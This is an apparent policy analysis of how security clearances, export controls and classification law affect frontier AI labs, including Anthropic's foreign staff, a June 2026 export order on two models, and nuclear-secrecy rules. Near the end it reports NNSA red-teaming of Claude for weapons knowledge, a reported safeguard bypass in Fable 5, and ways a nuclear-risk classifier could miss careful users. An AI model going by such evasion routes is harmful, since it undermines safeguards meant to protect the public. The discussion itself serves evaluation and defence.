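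Anthropic's supporters generally accept that the Department may buy from another supplier, as did Amodei, who repeatedly offered to help it switch. The supporters object to the punishment that followed. In *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the conservative magazine National Review called the designation "plain old bullying" and said nobody seriously believed that Anthropic would sabotage American supply chains. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage debate about the technology's risks.

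NSPM-11 is easier to defend than the measures of February and March. It lets agencies end their own contracts but doesn't stop other companies from dealing with the lab, and it requires a repeated pattern of conduct, not a single refusal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Section 2(d) does forbid "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. But Anthropic was concerned about surveillance that current law might allow, and a company that insisted on a stricter limit in contract after contract could be accused of a pattern of conduct.

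## Who can be hired and cleared: foreign staff at frontier labs

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, away from all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The order was an export control, so it would have applied with or without a facility clearance. For 18 days it divided Anthropic's staff by citizenship, as Part 117 does whenever a lab takes on classified work. A facility clearance is of little use to a lab unless enough of its employees can get personnel clearances, and with rare exceptions only US citizens can.

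### From the company's request to the investigation

Employees can't apply for clearances themselves. Under 32 CFR § 117.10, the company must first determine that an employee needs classified access to carry out a classified contract. It must keep its requests to the minimum number of people and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". A lab therefore can't clear engineers in advance for defense work it hopes to win.

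A company can start the clearance process before a new employee's first day if the candidate has accepted a written offer and the job will start within 45 days of the clearance.

The employee shows the security officer original proof of citizenship, such as a passport or naturalization certificate, and provides fingerprints. The employee also completes Standard Form 86, a questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, finances, drug use and police records. The security officer may check the form only for completeness. The company can't share the answers internally, even with the employee's manager, or use them for any other purpose.

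Access to Confidential or Secret information requires a Tier 3 investigation, while access to Top Secret or sensitive compartmented information requires a more thorough Tier 5 investigation. Investigators conduct interviews when automated record checks are not enough. Some agencies also require a polygraph.

Like companies, employees can get interim access, now called temporary eligibility. DCSA may grant it only if the agency has found no adverse information, and the eligibility normally lasts a year at most. Temporary Secret eligibility doesn't allow access to Restricted Data, and each intelligence agency decides whether to accept temporary eligibility for its own material. If DCSA withdraws temporary eligibility, the employee can't appeal.

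People who already have a suitable clearance from another job can skip most of this. DCSA must accept the earlier investigation unless it learns of significant new problems. Transferring a clearance within the Defense Department took about two days in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026).

### How officials judge an applicant

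After the investigation, officials decide the case under Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which took effect in June 2017 and applies across the executive branch. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints the directive's 13 guidelines. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling of protected information, outside activities and use of information technology.

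According to the research organization RAND, officials applying the guidelines make an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, weighing good and bad information together, but must resolve any doubt in favor of national security. An applicant with an unusual background can therefore be cleared, but has to supply enough information to remove the doubt.

Foreign relatives are probably the most common complication at an AI lab. Henderson (2019), writing for a clearance consultancy, notes that the foreign influence guideline particularly affects naturalized citizens, children of immigrants and people who live with a foreign partner. Having parents abroad doesn't disqualify anyone. Officials consider which country the relatives live in, whether they have ties to its government, how close the applicant is to them, and how strong the applicant's ties to the United States are. A naturalized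 researcher with parents in Toronto has an easier case than an otherwise identical researcher with parents in Beijing.

Dual citizenship matters less than it used to. Under the previous guidelines, exercising a right of foreign citizenship, such as holding a foreign passport, could disqualify an applicant. SEAD 4 relaxed this, which ClearanceJobs (2017) described as the only major change to the guidelines. A cleared employee may now keep a foreign passport but should disclose it when required and use a US passport to enter and leave the United States. Applying for a new foreign citizenship can still raise a concern.

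Whether **drug use** prevents a clearance depends heavily on timing. Marijuana is legal under California law, and in 2026 the federal government eased its classification of the drug. But the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) advised that the federal change has "no practical impact" on clearance holders, because ongoing use remains disqualifying. Past use is "relevant, but not determinative", in wording that a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) quoted. A researcher who smoked marijuana in graduate school and stopped years ago has a reasonable chance of being cleared, but one who used it last weekend does not.

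**Foreign income** falls under the same guideline as foreign relatives. *Understanding Guideline B*, an article on ClearedJobs.Net, quotes a passage of SEAD 4 that treats foreign "business, financial, and property interests" as a possible source of pressure. The size and source of the money both matter. A small pension from an old job in London is unlikely to create a conflict, but continuing payments from a Chinese state recruitment program probably would. Current work for a foreign employer can also raise a concern under the guideline on outside activities.

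### Waiting times and government costs

Published waiting times vary a good deal because they cover different cases and periods. The DCSA industry averages reported by ClearanceJobs include all cases. The government-wide figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* (2026) exclude the slowest tenth of cases and cover an earlier period, the last three months of 2025.

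| Average days for a first clearance | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Industry, all cases: getting started | 21 | 20 |
| Industry, all cases: investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Industry, all cases: decision | 117 | 126 |
| **Industry, all cases: total** | **197** | **243** |
| Whole government, fastest 90 percent: total | 92 | 205 |

The figures for all cases are more useful to a lab, because employees with family and work histories abroad may well be among the slowest tenth. The government-wide numbers also have problems. Jones found in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council first gave the Secret figure as 104 days and later changed it to 92 without mentioning the revision.

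The waits could get longer. DCSA's inventory of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the spring quarter, according to the council. Access to sensitive compartmented information can add further delay. At the advisory committee's March meeting, industry member LaToya Coleman complained that problems in nominating contractor staff for this access had gone unresolved for more than a year, according to the minutes (NISPPAC 2026).

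Since the government pays for the investigations, the main cost to a lab is the wait. In its price list for the year that began on October 1, 2026, DCSA (2025) sets these charges for Defense Department cases:

- $735 for a Tier 3 investigation and decision, and $6,240 for Tier 5
- $990 more if investigators need to cover time spent abroad
- $74 for an extra screening, which DCSA runs automatically when it finds a foreign connection
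- $94.80 a year to keep checking each person afterward

### After the clearance

The government used to reinvestigate holders of Top Secret clearances about every five years. It has mostly replaced these reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records alert officials to changes. The checks supplement what employees must report about themselves under SEAD 3. DCSA stopped accepting requests for periodic reinvestigations in June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors.

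About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled. Someone has to resolve each alert, even if it turns out to be trivial. At the end of the spring quarter, the council counted 27,000 pending cases that came from alerts, up from 9,000 at the start. Industry representatives told DCSA that employees with open alerts often keep working but can get stuck when they try to move to a new contract. They asked DCSA to contact the company's security officer earlier, since the officer usually knows how to reach the employee. One unresolved alert could hold up a whole team at a lab that needs to move a few cleared researchers between projects.

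If DCSA proposes to refuse an employee a clearance, the employee can ask for a hearing, but the process is slow. In one drug case, where the applicant had no lawyer, the government issued its reasons in August 2025 and the administrative judge denied the clearance seven months later (Borgstrom, 2026). In another drug case at DOHA, the applicant took five weeks to reply and ask for a hearing, and the government's lawyer was ready to proceed about a month after that.

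### The citizenship rule and its narrow exception

Noncitizens, including green card holders, can't hold a personnel clearance. Under Section 117.10, companies must make "every effort" to keep noncitizens out of jobs that may require classified access.

The exception is a limited access authorization, which DCSA can grant in rare cases. The noncitizen must have unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific contract, and there must be no cleared or clearable US citizen readily available. A senior official at the government customer must approve the request, and the noncitizen can't get temporary eligibility while it is pending.

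Even then, the authorization doesn't cover Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence, or anything the government hasn't approved for release to the person's own country. A British expert in machine learning might get access to particular Secret material for a Defense Department logistics project, but could not help evaluate whether a model reveals nuclear weapons secrets, however much the project needed the help. For a Chinese citizen, the rule about release to the home country would exclude almost everything.

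So the exception completely excludes some of the work where a frontier lab's expertise would be most valuable, including intelligence analysis and nuclear testing.

### How many AI researchers this affects

No frontier lab publishes the citizenship of its technical staff. The best available figures cover the wider field and measure birthplace or education. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in Just Security, cites research by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology showing that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites MacroPolo, a think tank project that tracked AI researchers, which found that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences took their first degrees in China. The MacroPolo figure includes researchers who work outside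 the United States.

Neither number measures the share of people who can't get a clearance. The 70 percent includes naturalized citizens, who are eligible, and could include Americans who studied abroad. Some of the people who earned their first degrees in China have also become US citizens. If a typical lab's staff resemble the field, its noncitizen share is lower than 70 percent, but the data don't show by how much.

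Visa records give only a partial count of foreign staff. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government approved 219 people for H-1B skilled-worker visas at Anthropic between fiscal years 2021 and 2026. This figure leaves out green card holders and people on other visas, and includes anyone who has since left. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that immigration policy could make hiring harder and that the government might single out its staff for visa action because of the company's political positions.

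### A hypothetical lab with 2,000 technical staff

Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical employees, 800 of whom (40 percent) are noncitizens. It wins a Top Secret contract that needs 100 cleared people. The waiting times and prices in this example come from government figures, and all the other numbers are invented.

| Team | Citizens | Noncitizens | Cleared posts | Share of the team's citizens needed |
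|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model research | 315 | 385 | 10 | 3% |
| Safety and evaluations | 180 | 120 | 15 | 8% |
| Infrastructure | 490 | 210 | 35 | 7% |
| Security | 85 | 15 | 10 | 12% |
| Customer engineering | 130 | 70 | 30 | 23% |
| **Total** | **1,200** | **800** | **100** | **8%** |

The lab appears to have plenty of candidates, with 12 citizens for every post. Infrastructure and security can easily supply their share. Customer engineering would be affected more, since almost a quarter of its citizens would move to classified work.

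Model research is the hardest group to staff, even though it needs to supply only ten people, because the knowledge it requires is specialized. If eight people understand the training method that the customer wants adapted, and six of them are noncitizens, the lab has two candidates. Either might refuse to fill in the questionnaire, or might use marijuana and not want to stop. The other six can't work under limited access authorizations because the contract is Top Secret.

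The lab fills 20 posts, mostly in security and customer engineering, with people who already have clearances. They could start classified work within days if their clearances transfer smoothly. On January 4, 2027, the lab also puts forward 80 of its own staff for clearances. At the current average processing time, they would get final decisions in early September, though individual waits would vary widely. A few might start earlier on temporary eligibility, but applicants with complicated foreign ties are less likely to get it.

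If eight of the 80 drop out or fail and the lab replaces them in September, the replacements would finish in May 2028 on average. The rule against a cache of cleared employees makes it hard for the lab to avoid this delay by putting forward extra candidates at the start.

The 80 investigations would cost the government $499,200, plus $29,700 if 30 of the applicants need coverage abroad. Both amounts are small relative to a frontier lab's contract.

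The other 1,920 existing employees carry on with unclassified work, and the clearance rules don't restrict their access to the lab's models. If the contract grew, the 1,120 citizens among them could apply for clearance later, but the 800 noncitizens would first have to become citizens, which usually takes at least five years from getting a green card. If the classified work became prestigious or led to promotion, the noncitizens would be at a lasting disadvantage.

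If the lab received an order like Anthropic's, all 800 noncitizens, including 55 percent of the model research team, would lose access to its newest models at once.

### What the June 2026 order did to Anthropic

The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. According to Just Security, it required a license to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including inside the United States. Export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the department sent the letter.

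Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which it considered a minor flaw. The government therefore seems to have issued the order because of a weakness in the product, and no public account accuses a foreign employee of wrongdoing.

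Anthropic couldn't screen its customers by nationality, so it shut off both models for all of them. It did know its employees' nationalities, and it cut off foreign employees' access. Neither its statement nor the press coverage makes clear whether American employees could still use the models internally.

Excluding foreign staff from a model in this way takes more than blocking their logins. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could make a deemed export if a foreign employee used a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent that passes requests to it. For example, a foreign engineer might ask a coding assistant to fix a bug without knowing that the assistant uses Fable 5. To comply, a lab has to trace every internal system that calls the model, and AI developers use their own models in many of their internal systems.

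The order may also have delayed fixing the problem that prompted it. If any of the people who built Fable 5's safeguards were foreign nationals, they couldn't test a fix on the model. Albergotti (2026) reported in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals, but the company hasn't published how many lost access or what work stopped.

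Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The decision applied only to the two models, so the department could issue a similar order for another model or lab. Just Security cites a report in The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after industry objected.

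Clearances require citizenship, whereas export regulations normally exempt green card holders and refugees from the definition of a foreign person. Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national", which would ordinarily include green card holders. Whether several hundred employees at a lab can do their jobs could depend on this wording.

### The case for graduated private vetting

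Just Security proposes that labs vet their own staff in proportion to the harm each person could do, instead of excluding people by nationality. Defense and semiconductor companies already do something similar under technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and on what conditions.

At a frontier lab, most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking would also have their foreign ties reviewed more closely, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there. The few who could copy a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would go through a process close to a government clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from SEAD 4, and continuous vetting. The lab would also log employees' prompts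 to its internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file.

The security argument for vetting staff by their access rather than their citizenship is strong. Citizenship is a crude test of who might steal model weights, since an American employee with large debts could be a greater risk than a Canadian with none. Vetting by access would apply to both, and it would also let labs keep researchers who might otherwise go to foreign competitors, including Chinese ones.

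However, it would not have prevented the June order, which made no exception for vetted employees. Export law would also remain an obstacle in some cases. Labs can release certain controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. A lab must apply for a separate license for each Chinese employee and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. For military technology under ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security concedes that labs may have to keep some employees off certain weapons tests regardless of the vetting results.

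Anti-discrimination law raises a more basic objection. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire or fire, though the citizenship ban doesn't protect people on temporary work visas. Both laws make exceptions for federal security requirements, so a lab can lawfully reserve a cleared job for citizens. A vetting program the lab adopts voluntarily doesn't clearly qualify for either exception.

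A review of foreign contacts that kept most Chinese-born employees out of senior research jobs could lead to claims of national-origin discrimination, even if the lab applied it to everyone. Those employees are much more likely than others to have parents in China and to visit them. The lab would need to show that the particular job justified each restriction.

Employers have already run into this problem with export rules. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum by wrongly claiming that export law prevented it. The department dropped the case in 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law.

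California privacy law is another obstacle to vetting staff. If a lab hires an outside firm to investigate someone's background, the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act requires the lab to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't be shared with the candidate.

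Just Security suggests two ways around this. The government could keep the sensitive information and send the lab only a recommendation, as part of the vetting help promised in NSPM-11. Or Congress could override the state's procedural rules for a small number of sensitive AI jobs.

Either change would make the vetting less fair to the person under review. An employee who loses a government clearance can contest the decision at a hearing, but a researcher who lost access to a lab's models because of a confidential recommendation might get no hearing and wouldn't know what to dispute. Private vetting also lacks the privacy protection in § 117.10, which stops an employer from using clearance questionnaires for other purposes. A lab that ran its own questionnaire would hold the answers, including details about employees' families, finances and health. Before adopting such a program, it would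 need to limit who could see those answers and provide a way to appeal.

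## What a cleared lab may publish: testing models for nuclear weapons knowledge

A facility clearance doesn't by itself change what a lab's employees may publish about their own research, including training methods and model behavior. Restrictions come from specific contracts, documents and subjects. They go furthest for nuclear weapons. Anthropic began testing its models on that subject in 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile.

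### Why the government can't classify most of a lab's discoveries

Executive Order 13526, the basis for ordinary classification, covers only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Suppose a lab with a Top Secret clearance uses its own money to find a training method that cuts costs by 90 percent. Officials couldn't classify the lab's paper on the method under the order, even if they feared that China would benefit from it. Regulating the company wouldn't give the government control of the information, because the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that isn't clearly related to national security.

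Section 117.13 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies this limit to contractors. Paragraph (f) covers unsolicited proposals and anything else a contractor originates outside a classified contract. Such information can be classified only if it falls within the limit and incorporates classified information the contractor had already received. The self-funded training method meets neither condition.

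An employee who asks an agency to decide whether new work is classified must mark it "CLASSIFICATION DETERMINATION PENDING" and protect it until the agency decides. A cautious employee can therefore delay a paper that turns out to be unclassified. The company can still label the work proprietary unless it drew on government material.

Classified information remains classified after it leaks. Under paragraph (g), a cleared company must keep protecting leaked information and notify its security agency if an employee downloads it. This is awkward for AI developers because they collect training text from much of the public web. The paragraph mentions employees but not web crawlers, so it isn't clear whether a lab must report a leaked document that its crawler picked up.

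Officials can also restrict a lab's technology without classifying it. For example, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control.

### How a result becomes unpublishable

Contract terms can block publication of a result that contains no secrets. Section 117.15 bars a contractor from publishing unclassified information "pertaining to a classified contract" without prior review. The contract security specification, form DD 254, names the office that must approve a release. The company tells that office roughly when and where it plans to publish, and must ask again before adding new findings. The section sets no deadline for a reply, which could be a problem for a lab that releases a new model every few months.

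A company can announce that it has won a contract without approval, unless the customer forbids it. The announcement can include the contract's general subject, usually its total value, and whether the company will hire more people as a result. Labs' announcements about national security work rarely include much more. The review requirement also covers sales brochures and reports to stockholders, so it will still apply to Anthropic's classified contracts if the company goes public.

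A lab's own writing can be classified if it is **derived from a classified source**. Suppose an evaluator reads a Secret report on the steps that most often defeat newcomers to weapons design, then writes 50 test questions about those steps. Even if the questions copied no sentence from the report, they would be Secret because they restate its conclusions. A table of scores for each question might have to be Secret too. Part 117 encourages companies to move a small classified portion into a separate addendum, so the lab might still get approval to publish the rest of the paper.

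Under the executive order, officials may classify a **compilation** of unclassified facts if it reveals a connection that damages national security and that the individual facts don't reveal. A hundred facts from physics textbooks might qualify if a government scientist arranged them in the sequence a weapon designer would need. The ownership limit still applies, so the executive order wouldn't cover the same list if a private researcher compiled it in a library, though the law on nuclear weapons information might.

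A lab that thinks its customer has classified something wrongly can challenge the decision in writing. If the customer doesn't answer within 60 days, the lab asks its security agency for help, and after 120 days it can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Part 117 bars the government from punishing a company for bringing a challenge. But the procedure covers only classification, so it doesn't help a lab whose customer won't approve an unclassified paper.

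### What cleared employees sign

Before seeing anything classified, an employee signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement with the government. The signer promises never to disclose classified information to an unauthorized person, and to check with an authorized official before disclosing anything that might be classified. The agreement lasts for life unless the government releases the signer in writing, so it still binds a researcher who leaves Anthropic for a foreign university. It doesn't override the legal protections for whistleblowers.

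To get access to sensitive compartmented information, employees must sign Form 4414. It requires them to submit any writing that contains such information, or describes activities related to it, for review before showing it to anyone without access. SF 312 has no such requirement. The government can enforce a promise to submit writing for review even when nothing classified is disclosed. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government conceded for purposes of the case that the book contained nothing classified.

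These agreements bind individuals, so coauthors can have different duties. One who has worked on intelligence contracts may need to submit a draft on models' hacking ability for review. A coauthor who has never held a clearance doesn't need permission but can't publish the joint paper until that review ends.

### What Anthropic and the NNSA tested

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA experts tried to get the model to reveal information that could help someone build a weapon, a method known as red teaming. The pilot later included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Amazon Web Services helped Anthropic prepare the model for government use.

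The tests took place in a Top Secret environment. Experts who know how weapons work can't type real design details into an ordinary chatbot. They also can't safely tell an uncleared engineer that an answer is right, because confirming it makes it more useful to a weapon designer. A Top Secret system protects both the experts' questions and their grades. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security planned for more such testing. It called for infrastructure that could test models using Restricted Data and for secure ways to transfer companies' models to government facilities, according to an excerpt in *Linkpost*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

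After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic's team. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories, and announced the classifier on August 21, 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

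Secrecy made the classifier hard to test. The NNSA couldn't give Anthropic all its knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic didn't want to give the NNSA its users' conversations. They instead used artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the NNSA supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

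| Part of the work | What Anthropic published | What it didn't publish |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming by the NNSA | That it took place, and which early models it covered | The findings |
| Risk indicators | Their purpose and how the company used them | The list |
| Test on artificial prompts | 94.8% of harmful prompts caught, no false alarms, 96.2% of labels correct | The prompts |
| Use on real conversations | Examples of correct and mistaken flags | Error rates, and the share of traffic monitored |

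### How much the numbers show

The three published percentages imply that about 73 percent of the test prompts were harmful. The classifier raised no false alarms, so every error was a harmful prompt that it missed. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8 percent of the whole set (3.8 divided by 5.2 is about 0.73). If the set had just over 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

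Eighty harmless conversations are a small sample for measuring false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting all 80 right. Even at a tenth of that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,700 of every million harmless ones. Because real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare, most flags in everyday use could be mistakes even if the classifier were very accurate.

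Anthropic saw false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic. Some users were only discussing events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons back in the news. A second tool, which summarizes groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the red teamers were using deliberately alarming prompts, and a patient weapons designer would probably be more careful.

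Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, called the project "security theater". AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear* reports her argument that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to the idea that Claude might recite a secret document, but it is less convincing if the danger is that a model could combine public facts into something that isn't public. The NNSA's red teaming could have shown whether Claude can do that, but its findings are secret, so outsiders can't check.

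In a later announcement about working with the Energy Department, Anthropic listed the classifier among its past projects and said it hoped to expand the relationship. The NNSA then sent the company stop-work orders during Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Trump administration. No public account shows whether testing of the company's models for nuclear weapons knowledge has resumed.

### Why Restricted Data is different

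The ownership limit in Executive Order 13526 doesn't apply to nuclear weapons information, which is governed by the Atomic Energy Act. *Security Classification of Information*, a history by Arvin Quist, traces the category of Restricted Data to the 1946 version of the act. The current version, passed in 1954, defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. The definition applies no matter who produced or owns the data, a principle lawyers call the "born secret" doctrine.

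The Energy Department's own regulation adds a step for private information. Under Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine that information produced privately in the United States, outside any government contract, is Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and can't delegate the decision. Section 1045.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires a notice in the Federal Register, though the notice needn't reveal any details. (Part 117 refers readers to § 1045.21 for this rule. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) had already moved it to § 1045.90 before Part 117 came out.)

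The statute and the regulation are hard to reconcile. The statute's broad definition supports reading information as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, so a dangerous answer from Claude would be classified as soon as it appeared on the screen, and the Secretary's decision would only confirm that. But the regulation provides that the department "may classify" private information, which supports the view that the answer would not be classified until the Secretary signed the decision.

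Employees with access to Restricted Data must submit for review any document they write that might contain it, even if they took everything from published sources. The Energy Department must review the document before publication. These employees also must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that appears in public.

Giving a lab's experts access to nuclear secrets helps the lab understand the risk better, but those experts can then say less about it in public. If a user posted an alarming answer from Claude online, the Anthropic employees best able to judge it might not be allowed to say whether it was correct. Their uncleared colleagues could comment, but they wouldn't know whether the answer was correct.

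### The Progressive case

The main court test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the government sued *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, over freelance writer Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It." Morland had no access to classified documents and worked from interviews and public sources. The magazine sent a draft to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. According to the findings of fact by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

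The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that the public needed the article to judge the government's secrecy. The government replied that the article was dangerous because it brought certain concepts together for the first time. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bomb, supported the government in an affidavit.

Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of the article on March 26, 1979. His ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) said the article contained concepts that he could not find in public sources. He accepted that nobody could use it to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought it could help a medium-size country avoid approaches that don't work. He cited the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had worked out the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in Life magazine, as evidence that a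 skilled person could learn things from public material that others would miss. His main reason was that a wrongly censored article could still be published later, whereas a nuclear war would be irreversible.

The government's case looked weaker by June 1979, because the magazine had discovered that two government reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed the three key concepts in Morland's article. In his ruling that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Warren still refused to lift the ban. He wrote that the government had declassified the reports by mistake and removed them once it noticed, so the information had not legally entered the public domain. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as too speculative.

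In September a newspaper in Madison published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979), and the magazine printed Morland's article in November.

No higher court therefore decided whether the doctrine is constitutional. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, considers Warren's opinion a continuing precedent for decisions about classification. But the opinion is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. Before Warren ruled, the media lawyer James Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*, pointed out that the government's theory didn't require it to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

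### Could a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a language model that produced working instructions for a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data, even if every fact came from a public source. Morland combined scattered public facts into something new, and a language model can do the same. They think a model with freely downloadable weights carries greater legal risk than one behind a company's website. A company can filter the answers of a model it hosts, but it can't recall published weights. If people could extract the nuclear information from the weights, the weights might be secret too.

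The law punishes a disclosure only if the speaker intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or has "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to do so. A company whose chatbot unexpectedly produced a weapon design could argue that it had no such reason. Zhang and Henderson doubt that this argument would protect the company much, because Warren seemed to infer the publisher's state of mind from the danger of the article. They add that labs have publicly warned that their models may soon pose nuclear risks, and that prosecutors could quote those warnings. If courts accepted such warnings as evidence, lawyers would have a reason to advise labs to say less about danger.

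The First Amendment is the main obstacle to using the doctrine more widely. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support in principle a proposal to classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act, but conclude that it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think courts would probably protect algorithms as speech but not model weights. If so, the government could restrict the release of a model more easily than the publication of a paper about it.

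A court might well accept that showing for a complete weapon design, as Warren did. It would be much less likely to accept it for a paper reporting that a model answered 60 percent of an unclassified nuclear physics test, and most of what a lab wants to publish is closer to that paper. Detailed transcripts and methods for getting dangerous answers are the uncertain cases. For these, the safest course is to ask the Energy Department first, as The Progressive did, but asking also carries a risk, because the government then sued to stop the magazine from publishing.

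### System cards and California's SB 53

AI developers publish system cards with their major models, describing tests and safeguards. Cards from 2025 show two approaches to nuclear risk. Anthropic's May card for Claude Opus 4 states that the company relies on the NNSA for nuclear evaluations instead of running its own. The card omits the NNSA's results, and the agency gives the company only general measurements and guidance. OpenAI's January card for o3-mini reports scores on nuclear and radiological questions, but acknowledges that the company's assessment was limited because it used no classified information or Restricted Data.

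OpenAI's approach gives readers numerical results but omits the steps that matter most to a weapon builder. The NNSA can test those steps, but Anthropic's card gives no information about how the model performed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new frontier model. These risks include the model giving expert-level help with a nuclear weapon. Developers must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove details where necessary to protect national security, public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets, or to comply with federal law. If they do, they must, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years.

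A lab can comply with SB 53 without revealing a classified result. Ideally, its report would state that the NNSA had tested the model and that federal law prevented the lab from publishing the findings. If even the existence of the test were classified, the lab might have to leave the test out of its report. SB 53 does not require a state official to approve redactions in advance. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but couldn't read the classified material without federal permission.

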